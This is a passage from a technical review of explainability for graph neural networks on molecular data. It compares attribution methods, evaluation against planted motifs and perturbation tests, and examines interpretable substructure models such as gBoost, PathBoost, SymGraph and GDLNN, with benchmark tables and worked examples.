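| Plain gradients | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.806 |
| Random nodes | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.920 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.727 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.431 |

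Grad-CAM weights each node's last-layer features by their average gradients, and PGExplainer trains a small model on the whole dataset to predict which edges matter. Even the best accuracy, an index of 0.324, is low. It would mean that about half the highlighted nodes were right if the explanation and the correct answer were the same size. GNNExplainer did worse than random selection, although a test on nodes may not suit a method designed mainly to score edges.

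No method was best on every measure. SubgraphX was the most accurate and the most faithful, but its explanations changed much more between nearly identical graphs than PGExplainer's did. Unfaithfulness was also about 60% lower when the planted pattern was a triangle instead of a house, which is discouraging for anyone looking for larger substructures such as fused rings. The comparison covers only methods published by 2021.

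### Did the network use the planted pattern?

A correct explanation could also get a low accuracy score because the supposed correct answer is wrong, as Faber and colleagues argued in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). The planted pattern determines the label, but the network may have learned to predict the label in some other way.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises an example in which a network's bias terms let it classify graphs without using one of the motifs. Suppose every graph contains either a house or a ring of five nodes, as in one of the datasets that Yuan and colleagues used. A network could learn to detect only the ring and compute the score for "house" as 1 minus the number of rings found. A graph with a house would then get a score of 1 from the bias alone. An explanation method that highlights the house would be scored as fully accurate,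 even though the network didn't use the house.

Faber and colleagues identify further problems with such tests:

- **Redundant patterns.** If several parts of a graph each determine the label, the network may use only one of them.
- **Trivial answers.** Simply selecting the nodes nearest to the target can score well when the pattern is always close by, without using the network at all.
- **Weak networks.** If the network predicts poorly, a faithful explanation should not match the pattern.

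*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that giving a network only the square or only the triangle from the house led to the correct class nearly as often as giving it the whole house. An explanation that highlights only the triangle would therefore score lower for omitting nodes that the prediction may not have depended on. The paper proposes searching for the smallest sufficient pattern for each trained network and using that as the correct answer.

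Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid redundant patterns, weak networks and trivial answers, so their scores are more informative than those from earlier synthetic datasets. But a generator doesn't control what a network learns from the data it produces. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark of graph explanations, notes that it isn't always clear whether the model used the supposed ground truth.

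### Testing an explanation by changing the graph

Researchers can test an explanation on the network itself instead of comparing it with a planted pattern. If a substructure drove the prediction, removing it should change the output, and keeping only that substructure should preserve it. Such tests also work on real molecules, for which nobody knows the correct explanation.

Schnake and colleagues add nodes to an empty graph in the order given by an explanation and average the model's output over the steps. In a two-layer GIN, this average was 3.92 for GNN-LRP, 3.81 for GNNExplainer and 1.39 for a random order. GNN-LRP did best in most of their tests, but GNNExplainer did slightly better in one on sentiment analysis.

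Some evidence suggests that methods that do well on these tests also do well at recovering planted patterns. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scores explanations by whether they are necessary and sufficient for the prediction. On three datasets with known patterns, this score was strongly correlated with accuracy against the pattern. This supports using the tests where the pattern is unknown, but the correlation comes only from datasets simple enough to have a known answer.

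The main objection to testing a substructure by removing it is that the altered graph can be unlike anything in the training data. The output may then change for that reason, even if the substructure played no role in the original prediction. Yuan and colleagues set node features to zero instead of deleting nodes because graphs are very sensitive to structural changes, but a molecule with zeroed atom features is also unlike the training data.

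The choice makes a large difference even in ethanol. What would the carbon–oxygen pair score without the first carbon?

| Method | Score for the carbon–oxygen pair |
|---|---|
| Add up the walks within the pair (γ = 0) | 2 |
| Set the first carbon's features to zero | 3 |
| Delete the first carbon, leaving methanol | 4 |

The walk scores are calculated with each ReLU fixed in its original on or off state. Deleting the first carbon switches on the unit at the second carbon, which adds 2. Setting the first carbon's features to zero also switches that unit on, but the blank atom still passes the second carbon's messages back to it. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and only deletion gives the network's output for a real molecule.

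In *GIN-Graph*, Yue, Qu and Gan (2025) used random graphs that each contained one of four small motifs and projected a trained network's embeddings into two dimensions. The motifs on their own lay far from all the clusters of complete graphs. This suggests that a test that keeps only the explanation may give the network a graph unlike those it was trained on, particularly if the explanation is exactly right.

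Removing the motifs gave a clearer result, with the network's accuracy on the four classes falling from above 99% to between 0% and 0.17%, presumably because it no longer assigned the graphs to any of the four. Each removal left an ordinary random graph of more than 50 nodes, minus four or five, so the graph's unfamiliarity to the network is a less likely explanation for the drop than in a test that removes most of the graph.

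*Zorro* (2021) uses a softer test called RDT-Fidelity, which keeps the highlighted features, fills in the others with random values, and averages the result over many fillings. This avoids relying on a single artificial value such as zero, although random combinations of features can also be unrealistic. A test must also account for the explanation's size, because highlighting the entire input is always faithful, as *BAGEL* points out.

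For molecules, the most convincing test is to edit one valid molecule into another, as in the earlier experiments by McCloskey and colleagues. Attribution scores can help choose which edit to try. If the model's output then changes as expected, the evidence does not depend on how a particular attribution method divides that output.

### From single molecules to a list of substructures

An explanation of one molecule doesn't show what the network uses in general. The obvious next step is to pool many explanations, and Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this for three properties. Their networks average the atoms' vectors and apply a linear classifier, so Grad-CAM gives each atom the score

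ReLU( Σ wₖ hₖ(v) ), where hₖ(v) is entry k of the atom's last-layer vector and wₖ is its weight for the class.

They kept every atom with a positive score and split these atoms into connected pieces. For each piece, they divided the number of times it appeared across all the explanations by the number of times the same substructure appeared in the whole dataset. For example, if a substructure occurs 50 times and the explanations pick it out 30 times, its ratio is 0.6. They ignored substructures that occurred ten or fewer times and listed the ten with the highest ratios.

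The lists included known groups: halogens for crossing the blood–brain barrier, amides for blocking the enzyme BACE, and aromatic rings for activating the oestrogen receptor. But the ratio depends on the data as well as the network. Pope and colleagues used explanations only for molecules that had the property and that the network classified correctly. A substructure's ratio therefore can't exceed the share of its occurrences that are in molecules with the property, and the ranking favours groups common in those molecules. They report this share for comparison.

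The counting also requires exact matches, so a benzene ring and the same ring with one extra highlighted atom count as different substructures. Such small variations are likely because each atom's vector depends on its surroundings. Most importantly, the ratio measures how often a substructure is highlighted, not how much it adds to the prediction.

Ying and colleagues propose aligning the explanations for a class and combining them into one typical graph. They call this challenging because the surroundings vary between examples and because finding the largest subgraph that several graphs share is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known.

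Yue and colleagues skip individual molecules and generate graphs that are typical of a class. Despite its name, GIN-Graph isn't a version of the GIN architecture and can explain other graph networks too. Its generator turns random numbers into an adjacency matrix and node types. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the generated graphs from real ones. The generator is trained to minimise

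L_G + λ L_c.

L_G is low when the discriminator can't distinguish the generated graphs from real ones, and L_c is low when the network being explained assigns them to the chosen class. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two.

The first term is needed because a high predicted probability isn't enough. In one MUTAG network, a graph with nearly every possible edge and a simple chain both received almost 100% probability for the non-mutagenic class, and their embeddings had cosine similarities above 0.9 with the class's average embedding. Yue and colleagues therefore filter out graphs whose ratio of edges to nodes is unusual for the class. They rate the rest by the cube root of the product of the predicted probability, the embedding similarity and a score for the edge ratio.

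On the motif dataset, GIN-Graph reproduced all four motifs after the researchers had pruned irrelevant nodes from its training graphs. An earlier generator, GNNInterpreter, failed on three. On MUTAG, neither method showed that both NO₂ and NH₂ groups are evidence of mutagenicity, although GIN-Graph produced carbon structures like those in the dataset. Its ten best graphs for the mutagenic class still had an average rating of 0.984 out of 1, so a nearly perfect rating doesn't mean that the graphs reveal the relevant groups. The researchers also used what they already knew about the datasets to pick the displayed graphs by hand from 1,000 candidates, which is harder to do when the relevant substructure is unknown.

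Even a perfect list of substructures would not give each one a fixed contribution, as a group-count model does. In the small network, the walks within the carbon–oxygen pair total 4 in methanol, 2 in ethanol and 0 in tert-butanol, where the three methyl groups keep every ReLU off. Under the basic rule, each total correctly accounts for one prediction and gives a chemist an edit to test, but no single weight for the pair fits all three molecules.

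## What do explicit path features gain and give up?

A modeller can predict from features that already have names instead of explaining a dense vector after training. The group-count model for boiling points does this with four groups that a chemist chose. Without such knowledge, choosing features is difficult because even small molecules contain a huge variety of subgraphs. *Jointly learning relevant subgraph patterns and nonlinear models of their indicators* (2018) describes either restricting the kind of substructure in advance or searching for relevant ones during learning. Restricting the list can leave out relevant substructures, and Morgan fingerprints, which record preset kinds of fragment, had the lowest score in the probe comparison by Akhondzadeh and colleagues.

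### From graph kernels to boosted subgraphs

A graph kernel is a function that scores how similar two graphs are. Many kernels are equivalent to listing the substructures of each graph, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, although a recursive calculation usually avoids writing the lists out. The Weisfeiler-Leman kernel compares colour counts, the shortest-path kernel distances between nodes, and the graphlet kernel counts of small subgraphs. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, predicts a graph's label from its similarity to the training graphs.

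Saigo, Nowozin and colleagues (2008), in *gBoost*, object that people can't easily interpret such predictions, because the features are numerous and implicit. Their method uses a limited number of explicit subgraphs instead. Each subgraph t casts a vote on a graph G:

h(G) = ω(2x − 1), where x is 1 if G contains t and 0 if it doesn't.

The sign ω is +1 or −1 and determines which class the subgraph's presence supports. The prediction is a weighted sum of the votes, and training pushes most of the weights to zero.

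In each round, gBoost searches for the subgraph whose presence or absence best predicts the labels of the training graphs, with more weight on graphs that the current model classifies poorly. It grows subgraphs edge by edge and skips extensions that can't beat the best score found so far. Suppose 100 molecules have equal weight, half of them are mutagenic, and a subgraph occurs in three mutagenic molecules and one harmless one. Any larger subgraph that contains it can occur only in those four molecules, so its score can't exceed 2 × 3/100 = 0.06. If the search has already found a subgraph with a score of 0.1, it can skip all of these larger subgraphs.

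On MUTAG, gBoost reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for both a graph kernel and an SVM trained on subgraphs enumerated beforehand. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the method's best test result over several settings. On another mutagenicity dataset, the three subgraphs with the largest positive weights matched known toxic groups: an aromatic amine, an aliphatic halide and a three-membered ring containing an atom other than carbon.

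A model built on explicit features can still use hundreds of them. On the second dataset, gBoost selected 317 subgraphs and reached 99.9% training accuracy at the weakest setting of its sparsity parameter, compared with 7 subgraphs and 70.9% at the strongest.

Some evidence already favored simpler patterns. In an earlier comparison that Saigo and colleagues review, sequences of labels gave better accuracy than trees or general subgraphs on all three datasets. On one of these, a set of compounds screened against HIV, accuracy was 83.2% with sequences, 76.7% with general subgraphs and 80.2% with gBoost.

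### How PathBoost selects paths

PathBoost uses labelled paths as its features. *A path-based boosting algorithm for exploring transition metal compounds* (2026) introduced the approach for molecules built around a metal atom. Meggio and colleagues then extended it to classification and numerical attributes in the paper where they claim that GINE entangles substructures. In another paper, Meggio, Pensar and De Bin (2026) describe a software package for the method and test it on regression.

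Paths start at anchor nodes. A chemist can choose the anchors, for example all metal atoms. Otherwise the method takes the categorical node attribute with the most distinct values, usually the element in a molecule, and lets paths start at any node. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. Give every graph the same initial prediction. For regression this is the average target, and for classification it is the log-odds of the positive class.
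2. Build a count matrix with one row per graph and one column per candidate path. The first candidates are the anchor labels.
3. Compute each graph's residual, which is its true value minus its current prediction. In classification, this is the label (0 or 1) minus the predicted probability.
4. Fit a decision stump, a tree with a single yes-or-no split, to the residuals. The path whose count it splits on is the selected path.
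5. Collect features for the selected path and its prefixes, which are the shorter paths with the same start. Each has a count, the average attributes of its last node and, if it has at least two nodes, the average attributes of its last edge.
6. Fit a small decision tree to the residuals using these features, multiply its output by a learning rate, and add the result to the predictions.
7. If this is the path's first selection, add all its one-node extensions in the training graphs to the count matrix. Return to step 3.

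The stump uses only counts, which keeps selection fast and prevents accidental patterns in the attributes from deciding which path wins.

Like PathBoost, gBoost searches for features during boosting, although Meggio and colleagues group it with earlier boosting methods that they say enumerate candidates beforehand. Saigo and colleagues report that searching during boosting took gBoost less than a tenth of the time that full enumeration took. The two methods differ more in how thoroughly they search, because gBoost finds the best subgraph up to a size limit in every round, whereas PathBoost considers only extensions of paths it has already selected.

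PathBoost can therefore miss an informative path if the path's beginning is uninformative. If every molecule in a dataset has exactly two metal–carbon bonds, the stump can't split on the number of these bonds. Paths that continue from the carbon to a nitrogen then never become candidates, unless the method can reach them from another anchor.

In return, the search remains computationally feasible. A dataset with 44 elements has 44⁵, or about 165 million, possible label sequences of five atoms. Each selection adds at most 44 columns to a model's count matrix, so 500 rounds add at most 22,000. The computation required still grows roughly exponentially with the maximum path length, and Meggio and colleagues recommend starting with a maximum of 3 or 4 in their package paper.

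### One round on three molecules

The package paper illustrates the method with three toy molecules, using platinum and zirconium as anchors. This is the count matrix after the first round, turned on its side so that each path has a row:

| Path | Molecule 1 | Molecule 2 | Molecule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Pt) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (Zr) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (Pt, C) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (Pt, Br) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (Pt, Si) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
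| (Zr, Br) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (Pt, C, N) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (Pt, C, C) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The stump selected (Pt, C) in the first round, so the method added the last two paths. It didn't add (Pt, C, Pt), because a path can't visit the same node twice.

For molecule 1, the tree receives the platinum count (1), the platinum's atomic mass (195.1), the number of platinum–carbon paths (2), the average mass of their carbons (12.0) and their average bond order (1.0). For molecule 3, both counts are zero and the other three values are missing, which decision trees can handle.

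Suppose the molecules have target values of 5, 3 and 1. The initial prediction is 3 for each, so the residuals are 2, 0 and −2. The three molecules have different platinum–carbon counts, so a tree can fit all three residuals exactly. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predictions become 3.2, 3.0 and 2.8, and the next round starts from residuals of 1.8, 0 and −1.8.

### What a path's contribution includes

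After training, the prediction for a graph G is

F(G) = F₀ + Σ f_u(Φ_u(G)), where the sum runs over the selected paths u.

F₀ is the initial prediction, and Φ_u(G) is the list of counts and average attributes for path u and its prefixes. The function f_u is the learning rate times the sum of all trees from the rounds that selected u. In classification, F is a log-odds score.

With explicit path features, every prediction is an exact sum of terms, each named after a path, so a user can list the terms without a probe or an attribution method. A dense embedding provides no such formula. Meggio and colleagues argue in their classification paper that this explainability holds for any base learner (the model fitted in step 6), even a neural network, because each term belongs to one path.

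A term's name can still mislead, because its function also uses the path's prefixes. In the toy example, the stump could just as well have selected (Pt, Br), which separates molecule 1 from the other two and reduces the error by the same amount. The tree's features would include the platinum count, so it could again fit all three residuals and add 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The list would then show a contribution from (Pt, Br) of 0 for molecule 2 and −0.2 for molecule 3 because their platinum counts differ, even though neither molecule has a platinum–bromine bond.

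For the same reason, deleting a term doesn't always remove a feature. If the model has selected both (Pt, C) and (Pt, C, N), the second term can still depend on the number of platinum–carbon bonds after a user deletes the first. The original version of the method avoided this because each term used only its own path's count.

### Three importance scores

The package ranks paths by how much they reduced the training error. With ℓₜ as the error after round t, the absolute importance of path p is

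Σ (ℓₜ₋₁ − ℓₜ), where the sum runs over the rounds that selected p.

In the toy example, the mean squared error falls from 2.67 to 2.16, so (Pt, C) earns 0.51 in the first round.

The relative score measures how hard a path is to replace. In each round, the package temporarily removes the selected path's column, uses the stump to choose a runner-up, and fits a tree for the runner-up. It adds only the difference between the two trees' errors to the selected path's score. If the runner-up is (Pt), its tree can't distinguish molecules 1 and 2, the error is 2.29, and (Pt, C) gets 0.13. If the runner-up is (Pt, Br), (Pt, C) gets nothing. These two runners-up tie at the stump step, so the score depends on how the software breaks the tie.

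Nested paths also cause trouble for the absolute score. The counts of a path and its prefixes tend to be correlated, so a prefix selected early may take the credit for both. An optional adjustment compensates for this:

adjusted importance(p) = importance(p) + Σ ρ(p, q) · importance(q), where the sum runs over the prefixes q of p.

Here ρ(p, q) is the correlation between the two paths' counts across the training graphs. In the toy data, it is 0.87 for (Pt, C, N) and (Pt, C). If (Pt, C, N) had an importance of 10, (Pt, C) had 60 and (Pt) had 0, the adjusted score of (Pt, C, N) would be 10 + 0.87 × 60 ≈ 62. That would be higher than the 60 for its prefix (Pt, C), but most of it would come from improvements that the model made without using the nitrogen.

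A path and its reverse are an extreme case of correlation. If paths can start at any element, every carbon–nitrogen–oxygen path is also an oxygen–nitrogen–carbon path, so the two columns are identical. Unless the software merges them, the stump splits on one or the other arbitrarily, and both can have a relative importance close to zero even if the pair is essential to the model.

None of these scores shows whether a path raises or lowers a prediction. A user has to examine the function f_u to see this, because the absolute and relative scores reduce it to a single number.

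### Classification: accuracy and macro-F1 disagree

*TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020) contains more than 120 graph datasets with standard evaluation code. Meggio and colleagues compared PathBoost with GINE and three graph kernels on 12 of its two-class datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated ten times. Scores in the table are percentages, and dashes mark runs that exceeded a 20-hour limit. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, so the smaller class counts as much as the larger one.

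| Dataset | Share of larger class | PathBoost accuracy | GINE accuracy | PathBoost macro-F1 | GINE macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 80 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 98.7 | – |
| BZR | 79 | 86.8 | 82.5 | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| DHFR | 61 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
| MUTAG | 66 | 89.1 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 80.5 |
| PROTEINS_full | 60 | 79.0 | 71.5 | 69.1 | – |
| PTC_FM | 59 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 51.7 | 53.3 |
| SYNTHETIC | 50 | 62.3 | 48.5 | 62.0 | 32.0 |
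| Tox21 ARE, evaluation | 84 | 83.4 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| Tox21 ARE, test | 79 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 54.4 | 59.1 |
| Tox21 ARE, training | 85 | 84.8 | 83.4 | 50.2 | – |
| Tox21 MMP, test | 84 | 85.8 | 82.0 | 62.1 | 61.1 |
| Tox21 MMP, training | 84 | 86.0 | – | 60.8 | – |

PathBoost was the most accurate of the five methods on six datasets, although its lead on one of them, the ARE training set, was only 0.05 percentage points. It beat GINE on 10 of the 11 datasets where GINE finished. But on the eight datasets with macro-F1 scores for both methods, each had the higher score on four.

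Class imbalance explains much of this disagreement. On the ARE evaluation set, always predicting the larger class would give about 84% accuracy, slightly more than either method achieved. The macro-F1 of that baseline would be about 46%, so both methods learned something, but not much. On the MMP training set, the Weisfeiler-Leman kernel reached 91.1%, five points above PathBoost, so the labels there were more predictable than PathBoost's score suggests.

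The widest gap is on SYNTHETIC, a set of artificial 100-node graphs. GINE's macro-F1 is 32%, about what a classifier would get by assigning every graph to the same class. Meggio and colleagues suggest that five layers or fewer may not be enough for graphs of this size. But the shortest-path kernel, which compares distances across the whole graph, reached only 45.7%, so limited range can't be the whole explanation.

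Another possible explanation is that PathBoost uses numerical attributes, while the three kernels compare only labels and structure. Each node has two features in SYNTHETIC and 30 in PROTEINS_full, where PathBoost leads GINE by 7.5 points. Meggio and colleagues don't specify which of these features GINE received. They found that PathBoost's lead on PROTEINS_full stayed between 6 and 8 points even with a tenth of the data, so the amount of data doesn't explain the lead, but a difference in inputs could.

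They also tested PathBoost with and without node attributes on about 200,000 molecules from the alchemy_full dataset. Its R² for predicting the dipole moment was 0.640 with the attributes and 0.603 without. The same comparison on PROTEINS_full would show how much of the lead depends on the attributes.

The comparison is simpler on MUTAG, PTC_FM and the Tox21 datasets, whose nodes have only one feature. PathBoost was more accurate than GINE on all six of these datasets where GINE finished, but GINE had the higher macro-F1 on three of the five where both methods have a macro-F1 score. PathBoost's clearest win is on MUTAG, where it leads by 6.3 points in accuracy and 3.4 in macro-F1. However, MUTAG scores depend heavily on the evaluation procedure. The Weisfeiler-Leman kernel scored 76.4% on MUTAG in this benchmark and 90.4% in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, a larger difference than any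 between the methods here.

### Regression: five wins out of six

The package paper compares PathBoost with GINE and a Weisfeiler-Leman kernel on six tasks, using five-fold cross-validation repeated three times. The table gives the average R².

| Task | Graphs | PathBoost | GINE | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL: solubility in water | 1,128 | 0.876 | 0.794 | 0.788 |
| FreeSolv: energy of dissolving in water | 643 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.848 |
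| QM9: HOMO–LUMO gap | 10,000 | 0.643 | 0.849 | 0.410 |
| tmQMg: dipole moment | 5,000 | 0.382 | 0.217 | 0.255 |
| tmQMg: HOMO energy | 5,000 | 0.584 | 0.098 | 0.150 |
| tmQMg: polarizability | 5,000 | 0.928 | 0.765 | 0.761 |

PathBoost performed best on every task except QM9, where its mean absolute error was 0.0227 and GINE's was 0.0122. Training on QM9 took 426 seconds per fold for GINE and 13 for PathBoost, but a graphics processor, which no method used, would have sped up GINE considerably. PathBoost used fixed settings while GINE used the best of six configurations, so tuning doesn't explain PathBoost's better results.

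### Did both methods receive the same information?

The three tmQMg tasks come from *Deep learning metal complex properties with natural quantum graphs* (Kneiding, Lukin and colleagues, 2023). Its dataset has about 60,800 metal complexes, each with one metal atom, and includes all thirty elements of three transition-metal series. In the benchmark, GINE received each atom's element as one of 11 classes: hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, fluorine, phosphorus, sulphur, chlorine, bromine, iodine and "other". All thirty metals were "other", as were boron and silicon, so GINE could distinguish metals only indirectly, through the atoms around them. PathBoost used atomic numbers, so a path from platinum was a different feature from a path from manganese.

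PathBoost may have had a second advantage over GINE in its input data. The benchmark used a version of the dataset in which atoms and bonds have attributes from quantum-chemical calculations, such as an atom's charge and the energy of its highest lone pair. The PathBoost package uses every numerical attribute by default, but Meggio and colleagues don't list which ones it received in this benchmark. GINE received only the element class and a single number for the bond type. Energies of orbitals on individual atoms would be very useful for predicting the HOMO energy, which is the energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital.

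Kneiding and colleagues measured how much such attributes help a message-passing network. Their network predicted the HOMO energy with an R² of 0.991 with the quantum attributes, and 0.734 with more generic ones, such as atomic number and electronegativity. For polarizability, the values were 0.995 and 0.993. The network had more than ten times as much training data as the benchmark's GINE, and it also received the length of each bond and the charge of the whole complex. The results therefore aren't directly comparable, but they show that GINE's 0.098 is far from the limit for message passing on this task.

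*Benchmarking physics-inspired machine learning models for transition metal complexes with diverse charge and spin states* also finds that models that include electronic information consistently do better on properties governed by electronic character.

GINE's mean readout is a further problem because it discards the number of atoms, and larger molecules tend to have higher polarizability. The benchmark also normalised the Weisfeiler-Leman kernel, which removes size in a similar way, and the two methods reached almost the same R² (0.765 and 0.761). PathBoost keeps the count of every path, including single atoms. Both PathBoost benchmarks used a mean readout for GINE, whereas Xu and colleagues used a sum for molecules because it gave better test accuracy.

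The element classes did not disadvantage GINE on QM9, whose molecules contain only hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and GINE clearly won there. ESOL and FreeSolv also consist of organic compounds, so the missing metals can't explain PathBoost's wins on them. PathBoost's results on these two small datasets are its best regression results for comparing the methods, although the readout and any extra atom attributes could also have contributed to the wins.

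### What path counts can and can't separate

1-WL, the colour-refinement test that limits GINE, can't distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl. Path counts can, because a path inside a five-membered ring can contain at most five atoms. But path counts fail to distinguish some pairs that 1-WL separates easily. The table gives the number of carbon paths in two pairs of molecules, counting each direction separately, as PathBoost does.

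| Atoms in path | Decalin | Bicyclopentyl | 3-ethyl-3-methylhexane | 2,3,4-trimethylhexane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 28 | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 36 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 44 | 44 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | **52** | **32** | 4 | 4 |

Decalin and bicyclopentyl first differ in their paths of six atoms. The maximum path length in the regression benchmark was 5, which is enough to separate them only if length is measured in bonds rather than atoms.

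Neither hexane has longer paths, so their path counts are identical, and a PathBoost model that uses only counts must give them the same prediction. 1-WL separates them after one round because only 3-ethyl-3-methylhexane has a carbon with four carbon neighbours. Adding the number of hydrogens on each carbon as an attribute doesn't help PathBoost, because the average hydrogen count of the last atom in a path is the same in both molecules for every path length. For two-atom paths, it is 1.75.

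Averaging can also hide differences when paths start only at a metal. Molecule 1 in the toy example has two platinum–carbon–nitrogen paths, which fit two structures. In the first, each carbon carries one nitrogen (two –CH₂NH₂ groups). In the second, one carbon carries both nitrogens and the other carries none (–CH(NH₂)₂ and –CH₃). Both structures have the same path counts from platinum and an average of two hydrogens per carbon. 1-WL distinguishes them because their carbons have different neighbours. PathBoost could separate them if paths could also start at nitrogen, since only the second structure has a nitrogen–carbon–nitrogen path. The package also lets users replace the average with a maximum, which would be two hydrogens in the first structure and three in the second.

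It is unclear how often such pairs affect accuracy. *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features* (2022) tests datasets such as MUTAG and suggests that classifying them may rarely require more than 1-WL, because the Weisfeiler-Leman kernel already does well on them. If so, the ability to separate graphs like decalin and bicyclopentyl probably contributed little to PathBoost's wins.

Paths record rings and branches indirectly, which matters more when someone interprets the model. Cyclohexane and nonane, a chain of nine carbons, each have 12 four-carbon paths. The tree for that path can tell them apart by also using the count of its shortest prefix, which is the number of carbons. The model could therefore respond to a ring while its list of features shows only (C, C, C, C). gBoost can select the ring itself, as it did with the three-membered ring.

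Functional groups pose the same problem. A nitro group contains two (O, N, O) paths, one in each direction, while a nitrate group contains six because its nitrogen has three oxygens. A model can separate the groups by also using (C, N, O), which occurs twice in a nitro group attached to carbon and never in a nitrate. But the nitro group's contribution is then spread over several terms, and a chemist has to work out which ones belong together.

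Meggio and colleagues report that the most important paths in the original study of metal compounds corresponded to ring structures and the metal's surroundings, both known to influence molecular properties. They leave a detailed explainability analysis for classification to later work. It is therefore unknown whether the top paths in their toxicity models match known toxic groups, as gBoost's top subgraphs did, or include fragments that merely accompany those groups, as in the fingerprint models of Sundar and Colwell.

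## Can a model learn substructure features and still keep them separate?

PathBoost keeps paths separate by counting them instead of encoding them in a learned vector. Other models also let training shape the features, but still give each feature its own count, dimension or term. How a model uses the features afterwards largely determines whether a user can tell how much each one contributes.

### Rules in place of message passing

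Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, propose SymGraph, which has no embeddings. It turns a graph into a list of counts:

1. For every node, take the subgraph within a fixed number of edges and give its shape an identifier, ignoring the labels.
2. Sort the nodes of that subgraph into orbits. Two nodes share an orbit if some symmetry of the shape swaps them.
3. Count the labels in each orbit. A small decision tree for that shape uses these counts to assign the central node a type.
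4. Count the nodes in the whole graph with each combination of shape and type. A second decision tree predicts the class from these counts.

A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate settings and keeps the best, chooses how many types each shape can have.

In propan-1-ol, the subgraph within one edge of the oxygen-bearing carbon is a three-atom chain with that carbon in the middle and a carbon and an oxygen in the end orbit. The middle carbon of the molecule has the same shape around it, but with two carbons in the end orbit, so a tree can give it a different type from the oxygen-bearing carbon. In propan-2-ol, the oxygen-bearing carbon has three neighbours and therefore a different shape around it. The count for that shape is a separate entry, so the hydroxyl group's effect is spread over several entries, much as in the Weisfeiler-Leman kernel.

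SymGraph can also distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl, which no message-passing network can do without extra inputs. The five atoms within two edges of each carbon furthest from the junction form a closed ring in bicyclopentyl and an open chain in decalin.

With a decision tree at the end, SymGraph was less accurate than GIN on molecules. It scored 81.4% on Mutagenicity, where GIN scored 83.0%, and 76.8% on NCI1, where GIN scored 81.2%. Replacing the tree with a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, raised SymGraph's scores to 84.8% and 84.7%, above GIN's on both datasets. But a forest can't be read as one set of rules. Geng and colleagues call this version a "gray-box" and explain it with importance scores for the patterns.

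The patterns are specific enough for a chemist to check. In the Mutagenicity dataset, they include aromatic nitro groups, nitroso groups and three-membered rings containing an atom other than carbon, all of which chemists associate with DNA damage. When the researchers recorded only whether each pattern was present, rather than how many times it occurred, the decision tree's accuracy on PROTEINS fell from 72.9% to 66.7%.

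### Mined patterns with a neural classifier

*GDLNN* (Jeon and Park, 2025) uses a small programming language to describe patterns in graphs. Each program lists some nodes, the edges between them, and the range of values each node or edge feature may take. A graph gets a 1 for a program if it contains a match and a 0 if it doesn't. An MLP predicts the graph's class from the resulting list of ones and zeros.

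To find a pattern, the method starts with a complete training graph. It then removes nodes or edges, or widens the allowed ranges, for as long as this doesn't lower the score

(matching graphs of the chosen class) / (all matching graphs + ε).

With ε = 1, a pattern that matches a single mutagenic molecule scores 1/2, while one that matches 30 mutagenic molecules and 2 harmless ones scores 30/33, or 0.91. The constant therefore favours patterns that occur in many graphs. The method repeats the search from every training graph and keeps the best patterns.

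GDLNN was about as accurate as GIN on Mutagenicity (81.1% vs 81.0%) and better on NCI1 (83.3% vs 81.3%). It did worse on PROTEINS (68.1% vs 71.3%), where an MLP that used only pooled node features reached 71.7%. The GIN here used mean or maximum pooling, which discards counts. This GIN scored 82.9% on BBBP, a dataset on crossing the blood–brain barrier, while Geng and colleagues' GIN scored 87.7%. The difference between these two baselines is larger than most of the gaps between models here.

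Every input to GDLNN's classifier has an exact meaning, but the MLP combines them nonlinearly. Jeon and Park therefore explain its predictions with LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model around one prediction. LIME selected between 5 and 1,000 patterns, and a list of hundreds of patterns is hard to use even if each pattern is clear.

An earlier model, PL4XGL, avoids this step. It uses the same pattern language as GDLNN but classifies each graph by a single high-scoring pattern, so the explanation is exactly what the model used. Its accuracy was 76.9% on Mutagenicity and 72.7% on NCI1, which is 4.2 and 10.6 points below GDLNN. Jeon and Park credit the neural layers for most of the improvement. But GDLNN also combines many patterns instead of relying on one, and testing a linear classifier on its patterns would separate the effect of combining them from the effect of the neural layers.

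### Keeping families of patterns apart

In *Explainable Graph Representation Learning via Graph Pattern Analysis*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) group substructures into families such as paths, trees and graphlets (small subgraphs). Their first method uses the pattern counts in each family to compute a similarity between graphs, then learns a weight for each family. On the PROTEINS dataset, paths received a weight of 0.75, trees 0.17 and graphlets 0.08.

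They list several drawbacks of raw counts: they ignore node features, take long to compute, need a great many entries and can't adapt during training. Their second method therefore samples subgraphs from each family, encodes every sample with a graph neural network, and averages the results into one vector zₘ per family. The graph embedding is

g = Σ λₘ zₘ, where the weights λₘ are non-negative and sum to 1.

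This keeps the families separate, but not the substructures within them. Nitro and carboxyl groups are both trees, so they share a single dense vector. The families also overlap, because a small subgraph can be both a tree and a graphlet.

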